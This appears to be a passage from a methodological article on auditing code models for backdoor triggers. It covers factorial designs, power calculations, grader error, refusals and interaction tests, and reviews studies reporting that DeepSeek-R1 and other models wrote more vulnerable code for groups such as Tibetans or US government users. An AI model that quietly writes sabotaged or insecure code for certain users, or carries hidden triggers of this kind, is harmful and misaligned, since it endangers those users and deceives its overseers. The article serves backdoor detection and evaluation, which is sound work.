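Looking at individual cells can also help before the auditor has a suspect. Suppose the auditor collects 20 outputs from each cell of the sixteen-run design, 320 in all, and flags any cell with at least 10 insecure programs. If the normal rate is 20% in every cell, a clean model has about a 4% chance of having any cell flagged. A four-attribute trigger fires in only one cell, but that cell has an 87% chance of being flagged. Detecting the same trigger through its main effects would take about 2,000 outputs.

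The rule assumes one normal rate for all cells, so it could wrongly flag a cell in which two separate weaknesses of a clean model add up.

### More cells, more tasks or more repeats

With a fixed number of outputs, using more cells does not reduce how often a trigger fires on average. An order-four trigger fires 20 times in 320 outputs, whether there are 20 outputs from each of 16 cells or 10 from each of all 32. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether avoiding aliases is worth writing more prompts.

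Within a cell, the auditor must choose between asking for many different programs and asking for the same program many times. Repeated answers to one task tend to agree, so they contain less information than the same number of answers to different tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this agreement in 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

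The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this agreement on a scale from 0 (repeats are independent) to 1 (repeats are identical). If each task has R repeats, treating them as independent understates the variance by a factor of

1 + (R − 1)ρ.

Zhou and colleagues found values of ρ between 0.59 and 0.95, with a median of 0.744. At the median, taking five outputs from each task makes the variance about four times as large as it would be if the outputs were independent. An audit that needs 126 outputs from different tasks would need about 500 if it took five from each task and every cell had its own tasks. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence intervals for these models by no more than 23%. The study measured whether programs worked, at a single temperature, so the correlation for security flaws could be different.

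Tasks from a common source can also be correlated. In Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, the standard deviation of the score on 100 maths problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the set had ten variants of each of ten templates. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) describes how a model repeats the same hidden security flaws in different applications with similar features. Twenty login pages may therefore give an effective sample size closer to one than to twenty.

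Varying the wording also helps. In simulations of surveys answered by language models, *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) found that using the budget for different wordings almost always gave more power than using it for repeats. Repeats are worthwhile when new tasks are expensive. According to a formula by Zhou and colleagues, if writing and checking a new task costs 25 times as much as generating one output, two or three repeats per task give the most precision for the money.

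The auditor can remove much of the variation between tasks by using the same tasks in every cell and changing only the attributes. Each task is then compared with itself, so a task that always produces insecure code cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons can reveal differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can. In the example, this works for sector, language, country and production use. It doesn't work for authentication, because a task either involves logins or doesn't, so the authentication effect needs more tasks than the others. The analysis should also treat all the outputs from one task as a cluster, which made standard errors up to three times as large in Miller's examples.

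### Testing many effects at once

The full five-factor grid has 31 effects. If the auditor tests each at the 5% level, a clean model has about an 80% chance of producing at least one significant result. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.15 and doubles the number of outputs needed to detect a two-attribute trigger, from 126 to about 255.

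Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/31, the next with 5%/30 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of findings that are false, so it detects more real effects but also produces more false findings. *evalci* applies either method to every comparison, so a user cannot correct only for the ones they choose to report. For a backdoor audit, it makes sense to screen with Benjamini–Hochberg and then retest the suspects, since confirming a suspect cell takes only about 40 new outputs.

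### Errors in the scanner

Someone or something has to decide whether each program is insecure, usually a code scanner or another language model. Its sensitivity is the share of insecure programs it flags, and its specificity is the share of secure programs it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship between the true rate and the rate the auditor observes:

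observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

The last term is the same for every cell, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one rate from another. The observed lift is therefore

(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × δ.

For example, a scanner with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity turns true rates of 20% and 60% into measured rates of 22% and 46%. The lift shrinks from 40 points to 24, and the number of outputs needed to detect a two-attribute trigger rises from 126 to about 374. All the effects shrink by the same factor, so the equal-effects signature remains.

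Some graders are much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model grader that detected only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with customer-service-style transaction agents. With 20% sensitivity and no false alarms, the lift in the example would be 8 points, and detecting the trigger would take about 750 outputs.

An auditor who knows the scanner's error rates can solve the relationship for the true rate. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a human-labelled sample and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. But the correction cannot restore lost information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1. In one *Catching One in Five*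 batch, the grader flagged nothing, so the corrected estimate was zero defects, although human reviewers had confirmed 23.

Asking the same grader repeatedly helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item from one model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

The calculation so far assumes that the scanner makes errors at the same rate in every cell. Suppose its specificity is 95% for programs with English comments but 80% for those with foreign-language comments, and its sensitivity is 70% for both. A clean model that writes insecure code 20% of the time in every cell would then appear to do so 18% of the time with English comments and 30% with foreign-language comments. The auditor can reduce this risk by removing comments and customer names before scanning and having people check a sample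 of programs from each cell, including some that the scanner passed.

### Refusals

A model may also refuse to write the program. Auditors often drop refusals before calculating rates, which biases the rates unless refusals are unrelated to what the model would have written. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) describes this bias in studies that use language models to classify people by name. Models are likely to refuse more often for ambiguous names and for some groups, so the remaining names are not a fair sample.

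Refusals can depend on the attributes that an auditor varies. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how refusals differ by the gender, religion, sexual orientation and nationality mentioned in a prompt. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused. When the prompts asked how it would feel about a social situation, it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans (a ratio of 2.15). When they asked what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans (1.76).

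Keeping the refusals and scoring them as ordinary answers did not solve the problem. Most of the seven scoring tools that Kashif and colleagues tried either treated a polite refusal as unbiased or flagged nearly everything. With one word list, including refusals lowered the measured disparity against North Koreans from 2.16 to 1.95, which made the group that the model refused more often look better treated. Refusals were also easy to miscount. The original filter missed 20 that used a curly apostrophe in "can't", and this error would have reduced the second ratio from 1.76 to 1.15.

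A code audit has the same weakness. Suppose the auditor sends 100 requests from a foreign-language electricity operator and receives 20 insecure programs, 30 secure ones and 50 refusals, so 40% of the programs are insecure. These results alone don't show whether the model is backdoored. A clean model could produce them if it would have written secure code for all 50 refused requests, which gives a true insecure rate of 20%. The backdoored model could produce them if it would have written insecure code for 40 of the refused requests, which gives a true insecure rate of 60%.

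Auditors should therefore count "refused" as a third outcome and report it for every cell. They can also calculate the rate twice, first treating all refusals as secure and then as insecure, which gives a range of 20% to 70% here. If the range is too wide to be useful, rewording the requests may reduce refusals. A difference in refusal rates may also be worth investigating, since an attacker could plant a backdoor that denies service to certain customers.

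### Testing for an interaction instead of an unusual cell

A cell can have the highest rate without any interaction, because two separate effects can add up. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) found that many audits of bias in language models mistake added effects for an interaction, reporting an "intersectional" bias when a model treats a combination of identities worse than each identity alone.

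Rahul and colleagues give the example of a model that rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. The two differences are at right angles, so Muslim women are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference group. That is further than either group alone, even though the two effects don't interact.

Their alternative first fits an additive model, a regression in which every level of every attribute has its own effect, with no interactions. The test statistic is the distance between a cell's average result and the model's prediction. In the code example, the model predicts a rate of 50% for foreign-language requests from electricity operators. The actual rate is 60%, and the extra 10 points come from the interaction.

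The next step is to decide how large a gap could arise by chance. Many audits shuffle the attribute labels among the results and recalculate the statistic. Shuffling removes the interactions, but it also removes the main effects, so it only tests whether the attributes matter at all. Rahul and colleagues use a method named after Freedman and Lane that keeps the main effects:

1. Split each result into the additive model's prediction and a residual, the part that the model does not explain.
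2. Flip the sign of each residual at random and add it back to the prediction. The main effects remain, but the residuals that made up an interaction now cancel out.
3. Refit the additive model and recalculate the gap for every cell. Repeat this for 2,000 artificial datasets.
4. Put the gaps on a common scale, so that small, noisy cells do not dominate, and record the largest one in each artificial dataset. A real cell is significant if its gap exceeds 95% of these maximums.

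Using the largest gap corrects for testing many cells at once, in this case 738. The researchers checked the method on synthetic data with known interactions or none:

| Statistic | How the chance distribution is made | False cells per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than each attribute alone | Shuffled labels | 66.1 | 48% |
| Worse than each attribute alone | Freedman–Lane | 0.03 | 32% |
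| Distance from additive prediction | Freedman–Lane | 0.09 | 84% |

With shuffled labels, the usual criterion raised a false alarm in all 150 datasets without an interaction. The new method did so in 8.7% of them, somewhat above its 5% target.

Rahul and colleagues then asked 13 open models to complete personality and mental health questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people with different combinations of six attributes. On average, the new method flagged 3.0% of the 738 cells and the usual criterion flagged 7.1%, with an overlap of only about nine cells per model. In every model, the largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation.

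The method has limits that matter for a code audit. When the researchers rounded synthetic answers to a few categories, false alarms rose to 20% of datasets, because rounding can turn additive effects into real interactions on the answer scale. Classifying programs as secure or insecure is coarser still. The test also assumes that residuals are as likely to be positive as negative, which is untrue of single yes-or-no results with a rate of 20%. An auditor should therefore first check the test's false-alarm rate on simulated clean data. The test also covers only pairs of attributes, so a higher-order trigger would appear in diluted form.

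For combinations with too little data, Rahul and colleagues used what they call counterfactual quartets. They took one invented person and changed only two labels, which gives the four versions needed for the interaction contrast: neither label changed, each one alone, and both. For comparison, they included two small changes they did not expect to interact, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class.

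The quartets confirmed the interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation in all 13 models, and it was typically about five times the yardstick. They also showed an interaction between caste and class in 12 models, which the larger test had missed because too few of the invented people had each combination.

An auditor who has a prompt that activates a backdoor can make the same comparison. The four cells are the original prompt and versions that change only the sector, only the language, or only those two together. With the example's rates, about 35 outputs per cell give an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. The total of about 141 is the same as for a two-attribute trigger in a full factorial, but here it applies to a trigger of any order, because the prompt already contains the other required attributes.

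The four cells should cover several tasks and wordings. In the study of invented people, the scene a person appeared in had a larger maximum effect than any identity label in all 13 models. Only about half of the flagged cells were significant again in a new sample. The main interactions mostly persisted after rewording, but their direction was less stable. With the original wording, 10 of 13 models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than expected from the separate labels, but only 5 of 12 and 1 of 12 did so with two other wordings.

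## What audits of code models have tested and what their designs can show

Since 2025, several teams have tested whether code models write less secure programs for some customers than for others. None planted a trigger, and none used a fractional factorial or a covering array. Each study still tested a specific set of factor combinations, and that set limits what its results can show.

### Organisations crossed with places

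The best-known study is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The US security company tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It kept the tasks the same and varied the system prompt, which always began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and could then add an organisation, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, which produced 30,250 outputs per model. It ran the model's weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have affected the results.

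With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline; the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

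CrowdStrike published its list of additions but not how it combined them. The list has 13 named organisations, 11 general descriptions such as "a financial institution", eight places or groups, and a "none" option for both parts. Crossing the 11 descriptions and "none" with the eight places and "none" gives 12 × 9 = 108 settings, and adding the 13 named organisations on their own brings the total to exactly 121. This design is inferred from the list, but it fits the total, and pairing named organisations with places or groups would have produced odd prompts such as "for CrowdStrike run by the Islamic State".

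If the inference is right, the main part of the test was a full grid of two factors, one with 12 levels and one with nine. Such a grid has no aliasing between organisation and place, so it would show whether Tibet and control systems each have an effect on their own and whether combining them has an additional effect.

### Two missing rates

The published figures cannot answer that last question. An interaction contrast needs four rates, and CrowdStrike gives two of them:

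| | No place named | Tibet |
|---|---|---|
| No organisation named | 19% | not given |
| Industrial control system | not given | 27.2% |

The contrast is 27.2 minus the rate for a control system alone, minus the rate for Tibet alone, plus 19. Very different explanations fit the two known rates, as these invented values for the other two show:

| Tibet alone | Control system alone | Interaction contrast | Explanation |
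|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 19% | +8.2 points | conjunction of both |
| 27.2% | 19% | 0 | Tibet only |
| 19% | 27.2% | 0 | control system only |
| 23.1% | 23.1% | 0 | two separate influences |

Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, an earlier account of the research, quotes a Washington Post article that gives rates of 22.8% for control systems and 42.1% for control systems run by the Islamic State. The article does not make clear whether 22.8% is the rate with no place named. If it is, the interaction equals 23.4% minus the unknown rate for Tibet alone. It would be 4.4 points if Tibet alone had no effect, and zero if Tibet alone raised the rate to 23.4%.

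The 22.8% could instead be an average over all nine options for place. If so, the seven options other than Tibet and the Islamic State would average about 19%, assuming equal weights, and control systems would be no riskier than usual for most customers. The two readings lead to different conclusions about sector, and only the full table of rates could show which reading is correct.

Uren (2025) makes a similar complaint in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. He asks what the rates were for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet outside control systems, and suspects that the published example was one of the worst. The largest effect measured across 108 settings will usually overstate the true effect in that setting, because chance helped make it the largest.

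CrowdStrike also describes a more elaborate request that combined several of the triggers it had found, asking for a website for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site with no real login protection, so anyone could open the page for managing users. In 35% of repeats, it hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. A request for a football fan club's site produced less severe flaws. The two requests differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which part of the Uyghur prompt mattered.

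### The power of 250 outputs per setting

CrowdStrike gives no margins of error, but its published rates allow a rough significance test. Fifty tasks with five outputs each make 250 outputs per setting, so 19% is about 48 vulnerable programs and 27.2% is 68. If all outputs are independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 percentage points and the p-value is about 0.03.

With 250 outputs per setting, the power formula for two rates gives an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of about 11 points from a 19% baseline, and a 59% chance of detecting a rise of 8.2 points. In a model with no biases, about six of the 120 settings compared with the baseline would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. A Bonferroni correction for 120 tests would require a rise of about 14 points, which the Islamic State result would easily pass but the Tibet result would not.

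This calculation may be too pessimistic. Every setting used the same 50 tasks, so a paired analysis could make the Tibet result much stronger. CrowdStrike says that several additions had statistically significant effects but does not say which test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

The interaction is harder to detect. Even with the two missing rates, a contrast from four settings of 250 outputs each would have a standard error of about 5 points, so only an interaction of roughly 15 points would be likely to be detected. That is almost twice the whole 8.2-point rise reported for the Tibetan control system. Detecting an interaction of 8.2 points would take about 770 outputs per setting. The grid is much better for measuring the effect of place alone. If the grid was complete, Tibet appeared with 12 organisation options, for a total of 3,000 outputs, which is enough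 to detect an average rise of about 3 points.

Errors in grading could also produce a difference of this size. A language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), and a person checked 85 programs. The grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. But the check covered fewer than one program per setting, too few to show whether the grader made more mistakes on code that mentioned Tibet. If it wrongly flagged secure programs 10 percentage points more often in those cases, that alone would add about 8 points to the measured rate.

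Refusals make the larger effects harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong and, according to the article quoted by Slashdot, 61% of those for the Islamic State. If control-system requests were refused at similar rates and the 42.1% counts only completed programs, it is based on about 100 programs. The requests that the model refused may also have differed from those it answered.

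### A replication with little room to show an effect

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Kroiz and Singh report that they could not repeat the result. They tested a control and two prominent triggers from the original study, and collected five outputs for each of 20 tasks. A language model graded the programs from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as vulnerable. They saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

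With 100 outputs per condition, the test probably would have missed the effect even if it was real. A rise from 19% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, would reach significance only 28% of the time. A relative increase that large was also impossible in this test, because about 85% of the programs in the control condition were already vulnerable and the rate could rise by at most 15 points.

Log-odds give a fairer comparison between the two baselines. The original rise multiplied the odds of vulnerable code by about 1.6, which would raise an 85% rate to 90%. Reliably detecting that 5-point difference would require almost 700 outputs per condition. With 100 per condition, the chance of detecting it is about 19%.

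One reader of the post first suspected that the tasks were too hard or that the grader was producing false positives, but after looking through the baseline programs, agreed that they were insecure. The tasks tended to have one obvious safe solution and one obvious unsafe one, such as two ways to build a database query. The model kept choosing the unsafe one, which left little room for a trigger to make the code less secure.

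Other tests have the same ceiling problem. *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark of insecure cryptographic code, found vulnerabilities in 56% to 89% of outputs, depending on the model. Across seven models, the rate was 76.9% for prompts with an insecure framing, 74.2% for neutral prompts and 71.7% for prompts with a secure framing. Even these explicit framings differed by only about 5 points, so a hidden influence would be very hard to detect on this benchmark.

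Kroiz and Singh also ran a better-powered test with 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests for code models, and graded the results with a code scanner instead of a language model. Again they found no noticeable difference. If the baseline was 19% and each condition had 282 outputs, the test had about a 64% chance of detecting the original effect, so its result is modest evidence against that effect. They also tried a yes-or-no question written for each task, and ordinary programming problems to see whether the triggers made the model less capable in general. Neither showed a difference.

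They cautioned that their own approach might be at fault. They had no security background, and the original post left out many details. Their work still makes it less likely that there is a large effect that would appear on any reasonable set of tasks, but it provides little evidence about an 8-point rise on the original 50 tasks.

### Places tested with only one kind of organisation

In May 2026 the US defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. Compared with a neutral prompt, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude.

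The prompts followed the same pattern as CrowdStrike's, with 27 settings. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists all of them, and most places appear with just one kind of organisation:

| Place or group | Organisations tested with it |
|---|---|
| United States | federal agency, defence contractor, power-grid operator, drug company, bank, human rights group, journalist, technology engineers |
| China | central government agency, technology engineers |
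| Tibet | financial institution |
| Uyghurs | human rights group |
| Hong Kong | democracy advocacy group |
| Taiwan | independence advocacy group |
| South China Sea | maritime monitoring service |

If the Tibetan financial institution received worse code than the baseline, the reason could be Tibet, finance or the combination, because the test includes no financial institution without a named place and no other kind of Tibetan customer. The two factors are confounded, like aliased effects in a small fractional factorial design. Here the confounding came from choosing customers that sounded realistic, whereas the designer of a fractional factorial can check the alias table before running the test.

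The United States and China are better covered. Each appears with both a government agency and technology engineers, which allows a two-by-two comparison of country and customer type. This comparison would show whether a model writes worse code for US government users than the separate effects of country and customer type would predict. Booz Allen published only the comparison between a US federal agency and the neutral prompt. That comparison changes country and customer type together, so a model that wrote worse code for any government would also show a rise.

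Some of the tests replaced the short addition with a longer description of the user, which introduced another confounding factor. In the neutral description, the user is only a senior software engineer. The American one adds classified defence work, strict security standards, rigorous review and pride in "hardened, production-grade code". Any difference in results could come from the nationality or from what amounts to an instruction to write secure code, and the two effects might cancel out. Booz Allen reduced the problem by including closely matched descriptions of an American and a Chinese telecoms engineer, and a plain "US federal agency" version for the code-auditing tasks.

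The 130% figure is hard to judge because neither document gives the number of outputs behind it or a margin of error. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times. The example prompt for this comparison is a request for an internal administration console, and if the figure comes mainly from that task, 15 repeats would be weak evidence. The percentage is also relative to the model's own neutral score, so a few extra flaws can produce a large rise.

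According to the appendix, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs (30%) for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Yet the five models refused an average of only about 35% of the prompts meant to provoke refusals. Some of the other unscored runs may have been audits, which do not produce a new program. Whatever the reason, the scored outputs are a selected group, which can bias comparisons between customers.

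The separate test of refusals had a stronger design. It paired requests about China with near-identical requests about Russia, such as requests for tools to detect each country's hackers, so most pairs changed a single attribute. Booz Allen writes that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases. That is hard to reconcile with its chart, in which DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8% of the China-related tasks and MiniMax M2.5 refused 80%.

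Booz Allen has a financial interest in the subject. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that the company sells AI evaluation and government technology services. Booz Allen's report recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and promotes the company's own testing tools. This is a good reason to want the rates and sample sizes for all 27 settings, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

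### Eight sectors with no clear difference

*SECDRIFT* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), the most careful study of sectors, found no effect. It compared neutral requests with requests from eight sectors, including energy, nuclear power, health care and defence. It used nine tasks, each chosen to elicit a different type of security flaw, and ran seven models five times on every prompt, for 5,355 evaluations. One model returned nothing, so the results come from the other six.

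The researchers' first sector prompts changed more than the sector. The neutral database task asks for a function that searches records by name, status and a range of values, and it specifies the inputs and gives a worked example. The nuclear version asks for a search of plant components by type and inspection date, with no specification or example. The researchers checked their prompts and found the same omissions in all nine sector versions. Six changed the program's inputs or structure, and three changed what the program had to do.

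They therefore added a matched baseline, which keeps the neutral task word for word and replaces only general terms with those of the sector, so that "database" becomes "patient DB", for example. This is the fairest comparison in the study:

| Prompt | Programs flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 33 of 235 | 14.0% |
| Matched baseline, sector terms only | 259 of 1,958 | 13.2% |
| Full sector prompt | 223 of 1,959 | 11.4% |

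The difference between the first two rows is 0.8 points (p = 0.76). Programs written from full sector prompts were flagged 2.7 points less often than those from neutral prompts, but this gap was not significant and came entirely from two tasks. In one, a file-reading task, the share of flagged programs fell from 16% to 1.4%. The neutral version let the caller choose the folder, while the sector version fixed it, which makes the flaw less likely. This change in the task may explain the improvement better than the sector does.

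Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran also wrote prompts for e-commerce and online education, which are not critical infrastructure. The rate for these was 10.5%, close to the 11.4% for the eight critical sectors, so any small difference from the neutral rate seems to come from adding a detailed setting of any kind. Among the eight sectors, rates ranged from 9.4% for emergency services to 13.5% for nuclear power, with energy at 12.4%. No sector's rate differed significantly from the neutral rate, even before correction for multiple tests.

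The study could have missed a moderate effect. It reports that it could reliably detect a difference of about 9 points in one sector. That is correct for a fall from 14%, but on the same scale a rise would have to be about 13 points, to 27%, to be equally detectable, so the study could easily have missed a rise as large as the one in Tibet. The sector figures also average over models, which would dilute a problem in one of them. But individual models had about 45 outputs per sector, and none had a rate above 22% in any sector. A backdoor that added 40 points in just one sector would therefore have been obvious if the scanners could detect the flaws it introduced.

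In six of the nine tasks, the scanners flagged no programs under any kind of prompt, but two people who checked 90 programs from those tasks found vulnerabilities in 24 of them (26.7%). For example, 14 of the 15 programs that displayed user profiles on a web page were open to malicious scripts. The missed flaws were no more common in programs from sector prompts (6 of 32) than in those from neutral prompts (8 of 29), but these numbers are too small to rule out a difference. In a seventh task, which involved loading saved data, the scanners flagged all 25 neutral programs, so no sector could have raised the rate. That left only two tasks that could show an increase.

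Three of these studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and their baselines have almost nothing in common:

| Study | Tasks | Grader | Vulnerable with no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 50 | language model | 19% |
| Kroiz and Singh | 20 | language model | about 85% |
| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran | 9 | two code scanners | 0% of about 10 programs |

In the last study the model returned an empty answer to 57% of all prompts, possibly because it used up its limit of 2,048 tokens on reasoning. The studies' baselines are so far apart that the disagreement between the first study and the other two is weak evidence that the Tibet effect was false. Differences in tasks and graders might explain the disagreement.

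### Conditional behaviour without a planted backdoor

A model can treat users differently without anyone intending it. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) described the user's nationality, gender and experience in 18 ways and collected more than 35,000 programs for purely technical problems. Adding these irrelevant details lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct solutions by an average of 1.54 percentage points but improved GPT-OSS-120B's results. The researchers found no systematic pattern in security flaws.

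Prompt language alone can also affect the code a model writes. Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, translated 460 tasks into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian and had native speakers correct the translations. Code from English prompts was not generally better. Chinese prompts did best on one set of Python tasks, while Hindi prompts led to riskier code. An audit that compared English prompts from a bakery with Hindi prompts from a power company could mistake this ordinary language effect for a trigger.

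*The Language of Security* (2026) removed one phrase at a time from security-related prompts to open models and concluded that phrasing affects how secure the code is, so even grammar may matter. Because a difference between two customers can have so many harmless causes, it is not enough to suggest a backdoor.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment instead, in which training on one narrow subject causes bad behaviour in unrelated ones. A model trained to follow the Chinese government's political line might learn to associate certain groups with bad things and then do worse work for them. The high rate for the Islamic State fits this idea, since that group has a bad reputation nearly everywhere, not just in China. The article quoted by Slashdot says the cause could also be deliberate sabotage under government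 orders, or lower-quality code from places like Tibet in the training data.

A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed the same biases, often more strongly. This suggests that the behaviour spreads through ordinary outputs, but it doesn't show where the behaviour came from, because a planted behaviour could spread the same way. The direction of the effect also differs between studies. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for American clients in CrowdStrike's tests, but Booz Allen found that a later DeepSeek model wrote slightly worse code for the US government.

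Some readers drew stronger conclusions than the researchers did. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, presented CrowdStrike's results as evidence of a combined threat of foreign influence and cyber espionage. Booz Allen called for a ban but says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher interviewed by Fox News, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted such triggers. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the evidence was too weak to support causal claims and that real government staff would be unlikely to identify themselves in a prompt. Heim answered a similar objection by saying that coding agents read whole projects, whose licence notices often name the owner.

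None of these studies shows intent. They measured outputs, and the same rates could result from a planted trigger, a side effect of political training or a gap in the training data. Showing intent would require other evidence, such as poisoned examples in the training data or records of how the developer trained the model.

### A test that crosses sector with language

No study has published the four rates that would show whether a sector and a foreign language have a joint effect on code security:

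| Study | English, no sector | English, sector named | Other language, no sector | Other language, sector named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | published | partly published | not tested | not tested |
| Booz Allen | published | partly published | tested, not published | tested, not published |
| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran | published | published | not tested | not tested |
| Afrin and colleagues | published | not tested | published | not tested |

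Official evaluations have not tested whether models write worse code for certain customers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers the Chinese model's abilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but not this question.

Booz Allen comes closest to having the answer. According to its appendix, every task ran in English and Mandarin under all 27 settings, one of which is a US power-grid operator. The company has reported only the English results so far and says its analysis of other languages continues. But the 1,016 scored outputs cover five models, 27 settings and two languages, an average of fewer than four per combination, so even the complete data might reveal only a very large effect.

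A new test could use three two-level factors from the example: sector (unnamed business or electricity operator), language (English or one foreign language) and country (not named or named). All eight cells are worth running because the full grid is small and has no aliases. Collecting two outputs for each of 200 tasks in every cell would produce 3,200 outputs per model, about a tenth of what CrowdStrike collected. If the outputs were independent, this would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a sector-and-language conjunction that raised the rate from 19% to 27.2%. Detecting a conjunction that also required a named country would take about four times as many outputs, which is less than half of CrowdStrike's total.

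A small pilot should remove tasks on which the model nearly always or nearly never writes insecure code, because they leave little room to measure a change. Every task should appear in all eight cells with the same inputs, function names and worked example. Native speakers should check the translations. The prompt should name the sector in one short phrase that adds no security instructions. Testing prompts that name a hotel chain, in both languages, would show whether naming any kind of business has the same effect.

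The auditor should hide from the grader which cell each program came from, then compute the interaction contrast for each task and average the contrasts across tasks. The auditor should also publish the number of insecure programs, secure programs and refusals in each cell, including cells that showed no effect.
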